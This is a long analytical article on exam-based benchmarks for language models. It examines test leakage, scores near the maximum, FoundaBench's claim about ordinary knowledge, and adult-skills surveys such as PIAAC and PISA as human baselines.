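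Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' converted totals were stable across exam years from 2013 to 2022. Heavy memorisation should have raised scores on the older papers, which had been online for much longer. This is weaker evidence against memorisation, because all the papers might have leaked to a similar extent, or the older exams might have been harder.

Comparisons between years also need every exam paper to be in the same format. LLMEval typed the 2024 mathematics questions both in the LaTeX notation that GAOKAO-Bench uses and in a plainer text notation. Some models did better with LaTeX and others with the plainer text. A change of format between years could therefore be mistaken for leakage, or hide it.

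### Changing or removing the question

Researchers can also change old questions to check whether models have memorised them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, using M3KE, a benchmark of 20,477 Chinese exam questions, and six small models, all far weaker than current ones. They tried three changes: removing the question and leaving only the four options, shuffling the options, and having GPT-4 reword the question. The results below are for high-school questions.

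| Model | Original (%) | Options only (%) | Options shuffled (%) | Question reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 25.6 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 31.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 43.7 | 27.7 | 47.6 | 37.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 47.3 | 26.5 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| InternLM-7B | 55.5 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 42.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 43.4 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.5 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 38.7 |

A model that recognised the options from training might still pick the correct one without seeing the question. When the question was removed, most of the models' scores fell close to 25%, the level of guessing. Liu, Jin and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM1 had trained on similar questions, because removing the question did not lower its score. But ChatGLM1 already scored at the guessing level with the question, so its score would not be expected to fall even if it had never seen similar questions.

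Shuffling the options barely changed the scores, so the models can't have relied mainly on remembering which letter was correct. Rewording the questions lowered scores more, by between 6 and 13 points for the five stronger models. Liu, Jin and colleagues conclude that newer models memorise more but don't fully grasp the material.

Memorisation could produce this pattern, but so could the rewording itself. GPT-4 may have dropped a condition from some questions or made them ambiguous, and small models can do worse on unfamiliar wording even when they have never seen the original. The study doesn't report how people did on the reworded questions. A ten-point fall in their scores too would suggest that the rewording was to blame.

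The team also deliberately leaked the test to ChatGLM1 by training it on between 20% and 100% of M3KE. Its accuracy generally rose, with some dips, but its best score was still somewhat below those of ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3. Those later models may still have seen some of the questions, but the result suggests that leakage alone doesn't explain their lead.

A small Korean test shows how hard it can be to tell from a correct answer whether a model had seen the question. On 17 November 2026, the newspaper Herald Business gave an AI model four Korean-language questions from the previous year's CSAT without the literary texts they were about. 장 (2026) reported in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* that the model reasoned from the options and answered all four correctly. With five options per question, the chance of guessing all four correctly is 1 in 625.

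Luck is therefore unlikely, but leakage is only one of the remaining explanations. The exam had been online for a year, so the model may have seen it in training. The model may also have known the literary works from elsewhere, or noticed that some options contradicted each other. Repeating the test with a new exam and little-known texts would rule out more of these explanations.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by keeping their questions private. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws a new test for each evaluation from a private bank of 220,000 questions. The questions come from sources such as university homework and exams that were not openly available. In tests of nearly 60 models over 30 months, it found signs of leakage that fixed public benchmarks could not detect. But outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes, as they can with a gaokao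 question and its official answer.

### Scores near the maximum

A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum. Soonchunhyang's CSAT results can't show whether OpenAI's or Google's model is better, since both scored 450. Either might also be able to solve much harder problems, but the exam doesn't include any.

Small gaps between scores near the maximum can also be due to chance. Suppose two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% answer 100 independent questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 points, so a 20-point gap is easy to detect. If the true accuracies are 97% and 99%, the standard error is about 2 points, as large as the gap. The test would need about 390 questions to make the gap twice its standard error.

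Errors in the benchmark also matter more at this level. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 99%, and one that scores 100% may have memorised the mistakes. In exams with written answers, the ranking can depend on the markers. The best and worst essays in the Yangcheng test were four marks apart, and two teachers might reasonably disagree by more than that over the same essay.

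GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval are now poorly suited to ranking the strongest models, though a failure on one of their questions may still be worth investigating. A full mark helps show whether a model can do the work expected of a good candidate, but not how far its ability extends beyond that.

Researchers still use these benchmarks. OpenCompass, the Shanghai laboratory's testing platform, still lists AGIEval as a supported dataset, although the platform's paper, *OpenCompass* (2026), criticizes inconsistent standards across fixed benchmarks. Wizwand, an automatically compiled list of results, shows best scores of 86.3% on a gaokao multiple-choice mathematics dataset and 72.9% on a fill-in-the-blank one.

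Those scores are well below what leading products achieved on new gaokao papers in 2026, so they probably come from smaller or older models. A team training a small model can still learn much from such questions, because the model will get many of them wrong. The list is evidence that researchers use GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval, but not that leading laboratories choose them to show off their newest models.

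## The objection that exam benchmarks miss ordinary knowledge

A model that scores 708 out of 750 on the gaokao has beaten nearly every candidate, but it might still lack knowledge that almost everyone has. Li and colleagues raised this possibility in a single sentence of their 2024 paper introducing FoundaBench, a Chinese benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They wrote that benchmarks such as GAOKAO-Bench, AGIEval and Xiezhi may not distinguish between levels of difficulty and "may not adequately correspond to the level of fundamental knowledge of ordinary people".

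The complaint about difficulty is mostly fair. GAOKAO-Bench takes all its questions from the end of high school, AGIEval sorts its questions by exam and subject, and Xiezhi has no grade labels, so nobody can pick out its primary-school questions. Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that only Xiezhi, among five earlier Chinese benchmarks, has any primary-school material. CMMLU has some too, including questions for young pupils on heatstroke, fires and first aid, which Li and colleagues themselves mention. FoundaBench labels its school questions by stage, not by measured difficulty, so it only partly solves the problem.

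The complaint about ordinary people is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as fundamental knowledge and on which people are ordinary.

### Fundamental, specialized and time-relevant knowledge

Li and colleagues divide the knowledge a model might need into three kinds. Specialized knowledge is deep knowledge of a particular industry or field. Time-relevant knowledge goes out of date. They argue that a general-purpose model need not hold either of these because it can look them up in a database. Fundamental knowledge covers everyday experience and basic theory. They define it as the knowledge "a person of normal intelligence in society should or would have", and they expect every model to have it.

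Under this division, much of AGIEval tests knowledge that a general model could do without. A quarter of its questions are about Chinese law. Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on tasks that needed complex reasoning or "specific domain knowledge".

The definition's weak point is the phrase "should or would". Most adults should know how to treat heatstroke, but many probably don't. Most would recognise a famous pop song, though nobody thinks they should. A survey can establish what people would know, but what they should know depends on opinion or the curriculum. FoundaBench includes both kinds of knowledge, with 985 common-sense questions mainly about what people would know and 2,369 school questions about what they should have learned.

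Li and colleagues justify the school questions by saying that almost all Chinese people have primary and secondary education. But compulsory education in China ends with middle school. Judging from the percentages in their results, 291 of the school questions come from primary school, 980 from middle school and 1,098 from high school. So a third of the whole benchmark covers material that someone who left school at fifteen never studied.

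### How the team built FoundaBench

The team chose topics for the common-sense part by looking at Chinese Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and popular subjects on chatbot platforms. The largest groups of questions are reasoning (289) and culture (264), followed by society (128), everyday life (111), science and technology (96), art (54) and entertainment (43).

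Many of these questions came from the internet, including some from civil service exams. Others came from web users who had written about traditional culture and daily life. The school questions came from Chinese school exams. The team discarded questions that had pictures, more than one correct answer, or more or fewer than four options.

This left gaps in subjects such as entertainment and art, so the team had GPT-4 write hundreds of new questions from textbook extracts and summaries of general knowledge. The first attempts were too simple and had unbalanced options. The team improved the prompt, partly by questioning GPT-4 about its output, and began asking for five options to make the questions harder, although the finished questions have four. Making questions harder is a strange aim for a test of what everybody knows, because a question that nearly all adults can answer, such as one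 about a festival, belongs in that test.

InternLM, the laboratory's own model, then corrected questions and answers in batches, with a few manual adjustments. InternLM and GPT-4, which both helped to prepare the test, took the top places in the results. InternLM could have replaced a correct official answer with its own mistaken one, and would then have earned a mark for repeating the mistake. The team could have checked for this by reporting separate scores for the questions that no model had written or corrected, but it didn't. The advantage can't have been very large everywhere, since GPT-4 scored only 11% on high-school Chinese under the strict CircularEval rule.

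Li and colleagues also borrowed two checks from psychological testing. The first is reliability, or whether a test gives stable results. They ran several models through the questions twice and found a high correlation between the two sets of results, though they don't give the figure. This is weak evidence about the questions, because a model that always answers a given question the same way will produce identical results both times, even if the question is ambiguous or the official answer is wrong.

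The other check is for validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Experts reviewed the questions, and human annotators answered them. The team expected the annotators' accuracy across questions to follow a bell curve. It removed questions on which accuracy was more than two standard deviations below the average, because it did not consider them common sense.

### What the models scored

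Li and colleagues tested 12 models under ordinary scoring and seven of them under CircularEval, which gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options. The table shows the CircularEval results. The column for other common-sense questions is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Reasoning (%) | Other common sense (%) | School subjects (%) |
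|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-123B | 43.9 | 75.1 | 50.6 |
| InternLM-70B | 49.5 | 74.4 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | 27.0 | 67.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 25.3 | 64.2 | 40.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 22.5 | 58.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.4 | 47.7 | 18.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 8.0 | 34.6 | 11.9 |

These models are now far out of date, but their results show that rankings on FoundaBench depend on its mix of subjects. Li and colleagues credit InternLM's lead to its Chinese training text, and the school results partly support this. InternLM-123B scored 48% in high-school Chinese to GPT-4's 11%, while GPT-4 led in high-school mathematics by 36% to 17%. A benchmark with more mathematics and less Chinese would have put GPT-4 first.

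The models scored an average of 28.69 points lower on reasoning questions than on what Li and colleagues call memory questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were much weaker at reasoning than at recalling facts. That would follow if the two kinds of question were equally hard, but the team doesn't report people's scores for each kind. If people also scored 25 points lower on the reasoning questions, most of the gap would be due to those questions being harder.

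Scores on reasoning questions also fell further under CircularEval, which Li and colleagues attribute to guessing. InternLM-123B's scores allow a rough check. Under ordinary scoring, it got 62.3% of the reasoning questions right. If it could reliably answer a fraction k of them and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.623, so k is about 0.50. CircularEval should remove nearly all the lucky guesses and leave a score of about 50%, but the actual score was 43.9%. The same calculation for the memory questions predicts a fall from 86.1% to about 81%, but the actual score was 75.1%. Blind guessing can therefore account for about two-thirds of the fall in reasoning but less than half of the fall in memory. The rest probably comes from questions on which the model had partial knowledge but chose a different answer when the options changed order.

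### The human reference lines at 60 and 68

Li and colleagues compare models with people using a baseline of 60 for school subjects, because that is the usual pass mark in exams, and 68 for common sense, the average score of their human testers.

The 60 line is not based on human test results. If the average Chinese adult would score 40 on the school questions, a model scoring 55 would fall below the line despite knowing more than most adults. A model could also clear the line easily and still be well behind the average adult, if that average were 75. The school questions make up 71% of FoundaBench, and the team reports no human scores for them. It judges them by whether they meet the standard of school exams and cover most of the syllabus. A benchmark made from gaokao papers meets the same kind of standard, so for most of its questions FoundaBench has no better claim than GAOKAO-Bench to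 represent what ordinary people know.

The 68 was at least measured, but it is low for a test of common sense. Li and colleagues say that a question isn't common sense if most people can't answer it from intuition and long-term memory, and that high human accuracy indicates a good dataset. An average of 68 doesn't necessarily break this rule, since 68% of testers could have answered each question correctly. But some of those answers must have been guesses. By the same calculation as before, a tester who scores 68% on four-option questions knows about 57% of the answers. On this estimate, the average tester lacked more than two-fifths of the knowledge a normal person is supposed to have.

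The rule for removing questions doesn't guarantee that most people can answer those that remain, because it compares each question with the others and sets no minimum score. Suppose an average of 68% of testers answer a question correctly, with a standard deviation of 15 points. (The team doesn't give the real standard deviation.) The cut-off is then 68 − 2 × 15 = 38%. On a bell curve, about 9% of the questions would fall between 38% and 50%, so around 90 common-sense questions would stay in the test although most testers got them wrong. If a set of tax-law questions had an average of 40% and the same spread, the rule would remove only those that fewer than 10% of people answered correctly, and the rest would count as common sense.

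A bell curve would be surprising on a test that contained only things nearly everyone knows, because scores on most of its questions would cluster near 100%. An examiner who is ranking candidates wants questions whose scores spread out around a middling average.

Under CircularEval, all seven models scored below both of these lines, which fits the paper's opening claim that models still lag behind ordinary people in basic knowledge. But the paper gives no sign that the human testers had to answer every rotation of each question, as the models did, so ordinary scoring gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, the study's best model, InternLM-123B, had already passed the human standard on the common-sense half of the objection. It scored 62.3% on reasoning and 86.1% on memory. Weighted by the number of questions, that is about 79% for common sense as a whole, 11 points above the human testers.

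### Who the human testers were

The paper doesn't give the testers' number, ages or education, or explain how the team found them. It also doesn't make clear whether the "human testers" who averaged 68 were the same people as the "annotators" whose mistakes led the team to remove questions. If the testers were university students or the laboratory's own staff, their average could be well above that of the general public.

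Li and colleagues chose four sample questions that most people could answer and most models could not. These questions may help explain the number.

| Question | People (% correct) | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an analogy between pairs of Chinese idioms | 63.33 | 0 of 11 |
| 1 July 2003 was a Tuesday. What day was 1 July 2005? | 80 | 1 of 11 |
| Fill the gap in 3, 6, 11, 27 | 86.66 | 1 of 11 |
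| Which solar term is closest to the day described in a line of Tang poetry? | 53.33 | 0 of 11 |

The smallest group that could produce all four percentages is 30 people, of whom 19, 24, 26 and 16 would have answered correctly. A group that small can show that a question is easy, but not much more. The poetry question is about the Double Ninth Festival, in autumn, and the answer is Frost's Descent, one of the 24 periods into which the traditional Chinese calendar divides the year. If 16 out of 30 randomly chosen adults answered it correctly, the true share among all adults could be from about 36% to 70%. So the team can't tell whether most people can answer this question, as its own rule requires.

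GPT-4 was the only model to answer the date question correctly, but its calculation was wrong. It counted 367 days between the two dates instead of 731. The two counts differ by 364 days, exactly 52 weeks, so both give Friday. GPT-4 also recognised the festival in the poem and correctly placed it on the ninth day of the ninth lunar month, but then chose a spring date.

These are good examples of models failing where many people succeed, but the team picked them for that reason, so they don't show how common such failures were. They are also poor examples of knowledge that exams leave out, because number series and analogies are standard material in aptitude tests, and candidates for the civil service practise them. Some of FoundaBench's common-sense questions come from the civil service exam, which also supplied 1,302 of the questions in AGIEval. In the ANGO benchmark, even people who sit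 or practise for that exam answered fewer than half of its general-knowledge questions correctly.

### The comparison that is missing

To show that GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval don't match ordinary knowledge, researchers would have to give their questions to ordinary people, which Li and colleagues didn't do. They also didn't report models' scores on those benchmarks alongside their FoundaBench scores, which would at least have shown whether FoundaBench ranked the models differently.

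If 30 people answered each of the 985 common-sense questions, the team collected about 29,550 answers. Giving the same people 100 questions from AGIEval and 100 from GAOKAO-Bench would have taken little extra effort, since it would have added only 6,000 answers.

The published human averages can't show whether exam questions are harder for ordinary people than common-sense questions. AGIEval's average is 67, almost the same as FoundaBench's 68 for common sense, but AGIEval's comes mostly from exam candidates. The similarity doesn't mean that the law exam is as easy as questions about festivals.

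This omission is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the new benchmark with similar ones, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. FoundaBench does better than most in having a measured baseline for common sense and in using statistical tests, which only 16% of the articles did. It also defines what it sets out to measure, as 78.2% did. But the lack of a comparison with rival benchmarks matters more here, because the case for building FoundaBench rests on a claim about those rivals.

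### The best case for the objection

Although the evidence offered for this objection is weak, there are other good reasons to think exam benchmarks leave out much of what ordinary people know. Some of the gaps are visible in the subject lists. GAOKAO-Bench covers only nine school subjects, so it has no questions about first aid, household safety or popular entertainment. AGIEval took logic questions from the civil service exam and left out general knowledge. FoundaBench has 336 questions on everyday life, society, art and entertainment, which the two older benchmarks mostly don't cover.

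The gaokao is used to rank candidates, so its examiners have little reason to set questions that nearly everyone can answer. A benchmark made from gaokao papers therefore tends to leave out the most widely shared knowledge, even within the school subjects.

This selection does little harm when the candidates are people. An examiner can assume that a candidate who solves a problem about logarithms can also tell which of four runners was fastest, because people learn to compare numbers long before they learn logarithms. The objection is most persuasive when it challenges this assumption for language models, which don't learn subjects in the order of a school curriculum. Hou and colleagues, whose E-EVAL benchmark includes the question about the runners, complained a few months before FoundaBench appeared that existing Chinese benchmarks concentrated on "advanced ability". They concluded that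 mastering higher-level knowledge doesn't necessarily mean mastering the lower levels.

FoundaBench's results support this better than the four examples its team selected. Averaged over Chinese, mathematics and English, InternLM-123B scored 44.0% on primary-school questions, 43.7% on middle-school ones and 44.8% on high-school ones, a pattern that would be very unusual in a person. In primary-school mathematics it scored only 20%. GPT-4's averages were more like a pupil's, at 45.3%, 37.7% and 36.3%. In physics, chemistry and biology, both models did clearly worse on high-school questions than on middle-school ones, so the curriculum's order of difficulty partly held.

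These results come from old models under a harsh scoring rule. A model that can score 708 on the gaokao is unlikely to have trouble with 3, 6, 11, but the gaokao score doesn't prove this because the paper didn't test it. A developer who wants to know whether a model has gaps in simple knowledge still has to test for them.

Some evidence counts against this objection. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared how 52 small models ranked on a range of benchmarks. AGIEval, C-Eval, CMMLU, MMLU and ARC all ranked the models in much the same order, with correlations above 0.7. GAOKAO-Bench fell into the same group, though it agreed less closely. ARC's questions come from American school science exams for grades three to nine. If such a test ranks models in much the same order as one with law school questions, a developer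 choosing between small models may lose little by using the harder test.

However, agreement on how models rank does not show how well they perform. Every model could score 30 points below a typical adult on children's science without changing the order. Zan and colleagues' result answers the objection that exam benchmarks rank models wrongly, but Li and colleagues' objection was slightly different. The result also covers only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The common-sense tests in the study agreed with one another much less than the exam benchmarks did.

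### Neighbouring objections in other work

Several other works criticise exam benchmarks on different grounds. In *CK12*, You, Wang and colleagues worry that a collection of exam papers may miss parts of the school syllabus. They built their benchmark from a map of 584 broad and 1,989 narrower points of school knowledge, so that developers can see which points a model has missed. This would cover neglected topics in chemistry, for example, but not knowledge that schools don't teach.

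*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) notes that doctors take their board exams at the end of medical school, so an employer can also infer from a pass that they have had years of training the exam didn't test. A model that passes has no such background. The untested background includes a great deal of ordinary knowledge, so this point is close to the concern behind FoundaBench.

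Some researchers assume that common sense questions are easier than exam questions. *VoxEval* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for speech models, describes common sense as the most basic level of human understanding and AGIEval as challenging, without measuring either on people. The assumption is plausible, but FoundaBench's human average of 68 suggests that questions labelled common sense are not always easy.

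Common sense can also be defined without an answer key. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), people and models say whether they agree with a statement and whether they think most others would. By one of the study's measures, a person has common sense to the extent that their views match the majority's. This avoids FoundaBench's problem with questions that most people get wrong, since the majority can't be wrong by this definition. But a popular misconception about treating burns would then count as common sense. FoundaBench's answers are meant to be both correct and widely known, which is closer to what most people would want from a chatbot, provided the team enforces both conditions.

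The most far-reaching criticism comes from Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists develop a test by trying its questions on a sample from a defined population and checking that the answers vary together as the theory predicts. In the simplest model, a person's score on question i is

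X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, such as mathematical ability, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects that trait, α_i is a constant and ε_i is random error. Scores from two groups measure the same thing only if people with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to assume that this holds between people and language models, and they want researchers to test it first.

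If they are right, replacing gaokao candidates with ordinary adults wouldn't solve the problem. Nor would FoundaBench's two checks, because the annotators' accuracy shows how the questions work for people and the repeated runs show only that models are consistent. But this criticism applies to claims about underlying traits, such as "the model has the mathematical ability of a sixteen-year-old". It has much less force against the plainer claim that a model can answer a particular set of questions that most adults can answer. To support that claim, researchers need answers from the model and from a representative sample of adults, marked in the same way.

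## What adults know of school subjects

Several large surveys test adults on reading, practical mathematics and elementary science, including adults who never chose to sit an exam. The surveys show how much gaokao candidates differ from a cross-section of adults, and which parts of the exam most adults would probably find hardest. They don't show how many marks an ordinary adult would get, because none of the surveys described here used gaokao questions.

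### Gaokao candidates and Chinese adults

China had 12.9 million gaokao candidates in 2026, equal to about 1.3% of its roughly one billion adults. The adult population is derived from a news report, *440m Chinese citizens have basic scientific literacy, says survey* (Li, 2025), which gives 440 million as 44% of people aged 18 to 69.

This makes the exam look rarer than it is, because people sit it once or twice and then remain adults for decades. If 13.35 million different people, the number of candidates in 2025, had sat the gaokao from each of the 52 birth years now aged 18 to 69, they would total 694 million, or 69% of the age group. That is a generous upper limit. At the 2016 level of 9.4 million a year, the share would be 49%, and counting repeat candidates only once would lower it further. So at least three in ten Chinese adults have never taken the gaokao, and the true figure is probably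 more than half.

The pool of candidates also changes from year to year for reasons that have little to do with what people know. RTHK's *Chinese uni entrance exam numbers down by 450,000* (2026) links the 2026 drop in candidates to a shrinking age group and to more teenagers deciding against academic degrees. If those teenagers would mostly have scored below average, the average candidate will look stronger without anyone having learned more.

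### How the OECD tests adults

The broadest evidence about adults comes from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs about every ten years. The latest round, in 2022 and 2023, tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions, which did not include China. Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, says the people tested represent 673 million people.

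FE Week, a British education newspaper, reports that nearly 5,000 adults in England responded, a response rate of 38%. If poor readers are more likely to refuse a reading test, the results will overstate how well adults read unless the statisticians correct for this.

The OECD tried to include adults who didn't speak the local language well enough to take its skills test, a group that such tests usually miss. Interviewers gave them a short questionnaire in one of 43 languages, and the OECD estimated their scores from their backgrounds. These estimates have little effect on the overall result. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts 31% of adults in the low-skilled group, and people who took the test account for nearly 28 of those 31 percentage points.

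PIAAC differs from a school exam because its tasks, according to the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, require no specialised knowledge and don't follow any curriculum. In one easy literacy task, people use a tablet to read a short passage about bread and crackers and tap the sentence that gives the moisture level at which crackers become soft. Only the last paragraph mentions crackers, and only one sentence in it mentions soft ones. A harder task adds a second article, about a process called retrogradation, and asks people to put three ways of storing bread in order.

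Few adults will have heard of retrogradation, but the article contains the information they need. A gaokao chemistry question can be written for candidates who have already learned the term. Lucky guesses are also less likely in PIAAC than in a multiple-choice exam. In one numeracy item from *PIAAC Sample Tasks*, published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), people type in a number based on a graphic, and any value between −4 and −5 counts as correct.

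### What the levels mean

Like the Rasch model, PIAAC places people and tasks on a single scale, in its case from 0 to 500. People have a 50% chance of correctly answering items at their own level in the Rasch model, but about a 67% chance in PIAAC, because the OECD uses a stricter convention.

The table gives average shares across the participating OECD countries, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

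| Level (points) | Literacy (% of adults) | Numeracy (% of adults) | What people at this level can typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (under 176) | 8.9 | 8.6 | Understand single sentences; solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 (176 to 225) | 17.1 | 16.3 | Find clearly signposted information on a page; use common fractions and percentages |
| 2 (226 to 275) | 31.4 | 30.6 | Draw simple inferences from longer texts; read slightly complex charts |
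| 3 (276 to 325) | 30.9 | 30.6 | Compare information across dense texts; solve problems with several conditions |
| 4 (326 to 375) | 10.6 | 12.2 | Work through long texts on unfamiliar subjects; apply more formal mathematics |
| 5 (376 and over) | 1.1 | 1.7 | Analyse complex, formal mathematics (the test had no literacy tasks this hard) |

About a quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in each subject, and about a fifth are at that level in both. Fewer than half reach Level 3 in either. A gaokao paper contains long reading passages and problems with several conditions, so many adults in these countries would have trouble with it even if it required no memory of a syllabus.

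We can't use the levels to judge how hard gaokao questions would be for adults, because nobody has placed those questions on the scale. Level 3 doesn't correspond to a school year, and the OECD says it has not set a minimum level that adults need to function in society. It also warns against treating these skills as basic, since the hardest tasks are demanding.

The share of adults with low skills in literacy, numeracy or both varies widely by country. It is 13% in Japan, 32% in Singapore, 37% in South Korea and the United States, and 61% in Chile. Japan and South Korea both have demanding university entrance exams, yet the share is almost three times as large in South Korea. We therefore can't use the difficulty of China's entrance exam to estimate how well its adults read or calculate.

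### Elementary science in the United States

Surveys of scientific knowledge come closer to school subjects. For decades, interviewers have asked samples of American adults the same short set of factual questions. In 2018, 86% knew that the centre of the Earth is very hot, up from 80% in 1988, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020). The average score on the whole quiz was lower, at 62% in 2018 compared with 59% in 1992, according to the Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts* (2020).

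| Highest qualification | Correct in 1992 (%) | Correct in 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 44 | 41 |
| High school diploma | 59 | 60 |
| Bachelor's degree | 73 | 73 |
| All adults | 59 | 62 |

The figures by qualification come from the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts, by respondent characteristic* (2020). None of the three groups improved by more than a point in 26 years, but the overall average rose by three, most likely because more Americans now have degrees.

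People without a high school diploma averaged 41% on the quiz. Guessing would average 50% on true-or-false questions, such as the one about the Earth's centre, so many of them must have held a mistaken belief or given no answer on those questions. People with bachelor's degrees still missed more than a quarter of the questions, although the quiz requires nothing like the calculations in a gaokao physics paper.

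Even a simple factual question may measure belief rather than knowledge. In 2018, 49% of Americans said that human beings developed from earlier animals, and 38% said that the universe began with a big explosion. NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, notes that the National Science Board has left both questions out of its assessment since 2010 because the answers may reflect personal belief. Someone can know what biologists say about human origins and reject it. Questions about religion, medicine or history in a common-sense benchmark could have the same problem, so a low human score on them wouldn't show that people had never learned the official answer.

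### China's survey of scientific literacy

The China Association for Science and Technology runs a national survey of adults in China. *Structural Characteristics and Development Trends of Chinese Citizens' Scientific Literacy* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.74% of citizens were scientifically literate in 2025. Taken alone, this figure could suggest that about five out of six Chinese adults know hardly any science.

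The figure depends on a demanding threshold. The Star's *China’s hi-tech ambitions under threat with scientific literacy inadequate* (2023) explains that people count as literate if they score at least 70 out of 100. Someone who scores 69 doesn't count. The results for 2024, given by Gong (2025), in *China's scientific literacy surges*, show how much the choice of threshold matters. That year 44% of adults met the basic standard, 15.37% were literate and 2.30% reached a high level. All three figures describe the same people taking the same test. (Gong gives the ages as 16 to 69, while Li gives 18 to 69.)

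The score measures more than what people remember from science lessons. Factual knowledge accounts for 40 of the 100 points, and the other 60 are for scientific methods, critical thinking and similar abilities. Someone with full marks in those areas could reach 70 with only 10 of the 40 knowledge points. The official definition, as quoted by China's State Council, includes the ability to "utilize knowledge to solve real-world problems", which is quite different from balancing a chemical equation.

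FoundaBench defines fundamental knowledge as what a normal person "should or would" have. In the Chinese survey, about one in six adults meets the government's standard, a score of 70. A national plan from 2021 aimed for 15% to meet it by 2025 and 25% by 2035, and even the later target would leave three-quarters of adults below the standard. A benchmark of what people should know about science would therefore be much harder than one of what most of them do know.

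### Age, schooling and forgetting

An adult may do badly on a school question because they forgot the material or were never taught it. Surveys of all adults can't easily separate the two. In PIAAC, people aged 55 to 65 scored lower on average than younger adults in every subject. Some of them may have forgotten things, but in many countries they also spent fewer years at school. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to compare people who took the same course and learned it equally well but finished it at different times.

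Adults with a university-level education scored 33 points higher in PIAAC literacy than those who stopped after upper secondary school, who scored 43 points higher than those who never finished it. These gaps are large, since the standard deviation among all adults is 55 points. It is unclear how much of the difference schooling caused, because stronger readers also tend to stay in education longer.

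More surprisingly, people aged 25 to 34 did best, ahead of those aged 16 to 24, many of whom were still studying. Reading and practical mathematics skills evidently don't start to decline as soon as people stop studying, and they may well improve with use at work.

Workers use school algebra much less often than they read. According to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, 52% of workers in 39 countries and regions read memos or emails every day, but only 17% use simple algebra or formulas daily and 3% use advanced mathematics or statistics. If practice slows forgetting, as seems likely, most adults will retain their reading skills far better than their knowledge of logarithms. Engineers who use formulas every day and parents who help with mathematics homework are exceptions.

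### AI results on PIAAC

The OECD has compared AI with the adults who took PIAAC by relying on expert judgment rather than giving any model the test. In 2021, it showed the questions to 11 computer scientists and asked which ones AI could answer. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later added their views on numeracy. The OECD counted a question as solvable if most of the experts thought AI could answer it.

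| | Literacy (% of questions) | Numeracy (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, as judged by the experts in 2021 | 80 | 66 |
| Average adult | 50 | 57 |
| Adult at Level 3 | 67 | 74 |
| Adult at Level 4 | 86 | 90 |

The literacy estimate is more reliable than the numeracy estimate. In numeracy, five experts thought AI would fail most questions and five thought it would pass most, so a single vote often decided the result. The experts' numeracy estimate was also lower in 2021 than in a similar exercise in 2016, although AI had surely not become worse at mathematics in between. Much of the disagreement was over what counted as AI. Some experts imagined a separate program for each type of question, while others imagined one system that could handle them all.

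The experts expected AI to be able to answer every PIAAC question by 2026. That forecast was probably good for plain-text questions, since the newest OpenAI and Google models got full marks on South Korea's university entrance exam. It is less certain for questions with unusual graphics or interactive tools, which exam benchmarks mostly leave out.

The OECD chose literacy tasks of widely varying difficulty so that it could measure both weak and strong readers. We would expect an average near the middle on such a test, so the average adult's 50% isn't a mark out of 100 for ordinary knowledge.

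### AI results on PISA

The OECD gave models real questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. PISA is a better guide to a whole generation than the gaokao, because countries sample pupils whether or not they plan to go to university. The questions mostly test whether pupils can use knowledge in everyday situations.

The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) gives the mathematics results, and the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* gives the reading and science results.

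| | Reading (%) | Science (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 73 | 66 | 35 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 85 | 84 | 40 |
| 15-year-old students | Below both models | Below both models | 51 |

GPT-4 scored 40% in practical mathematics, below the average 15-year-old, although its SAT mathematics results from the same period were well above the median candidate's. Someone who knew only the SAT results would hardly have expected this. For the models of 2023, this is better evidence for FoundaBench's objection than anything in the FoundaBench paper, because the human scores here come from a broad sample of young people.

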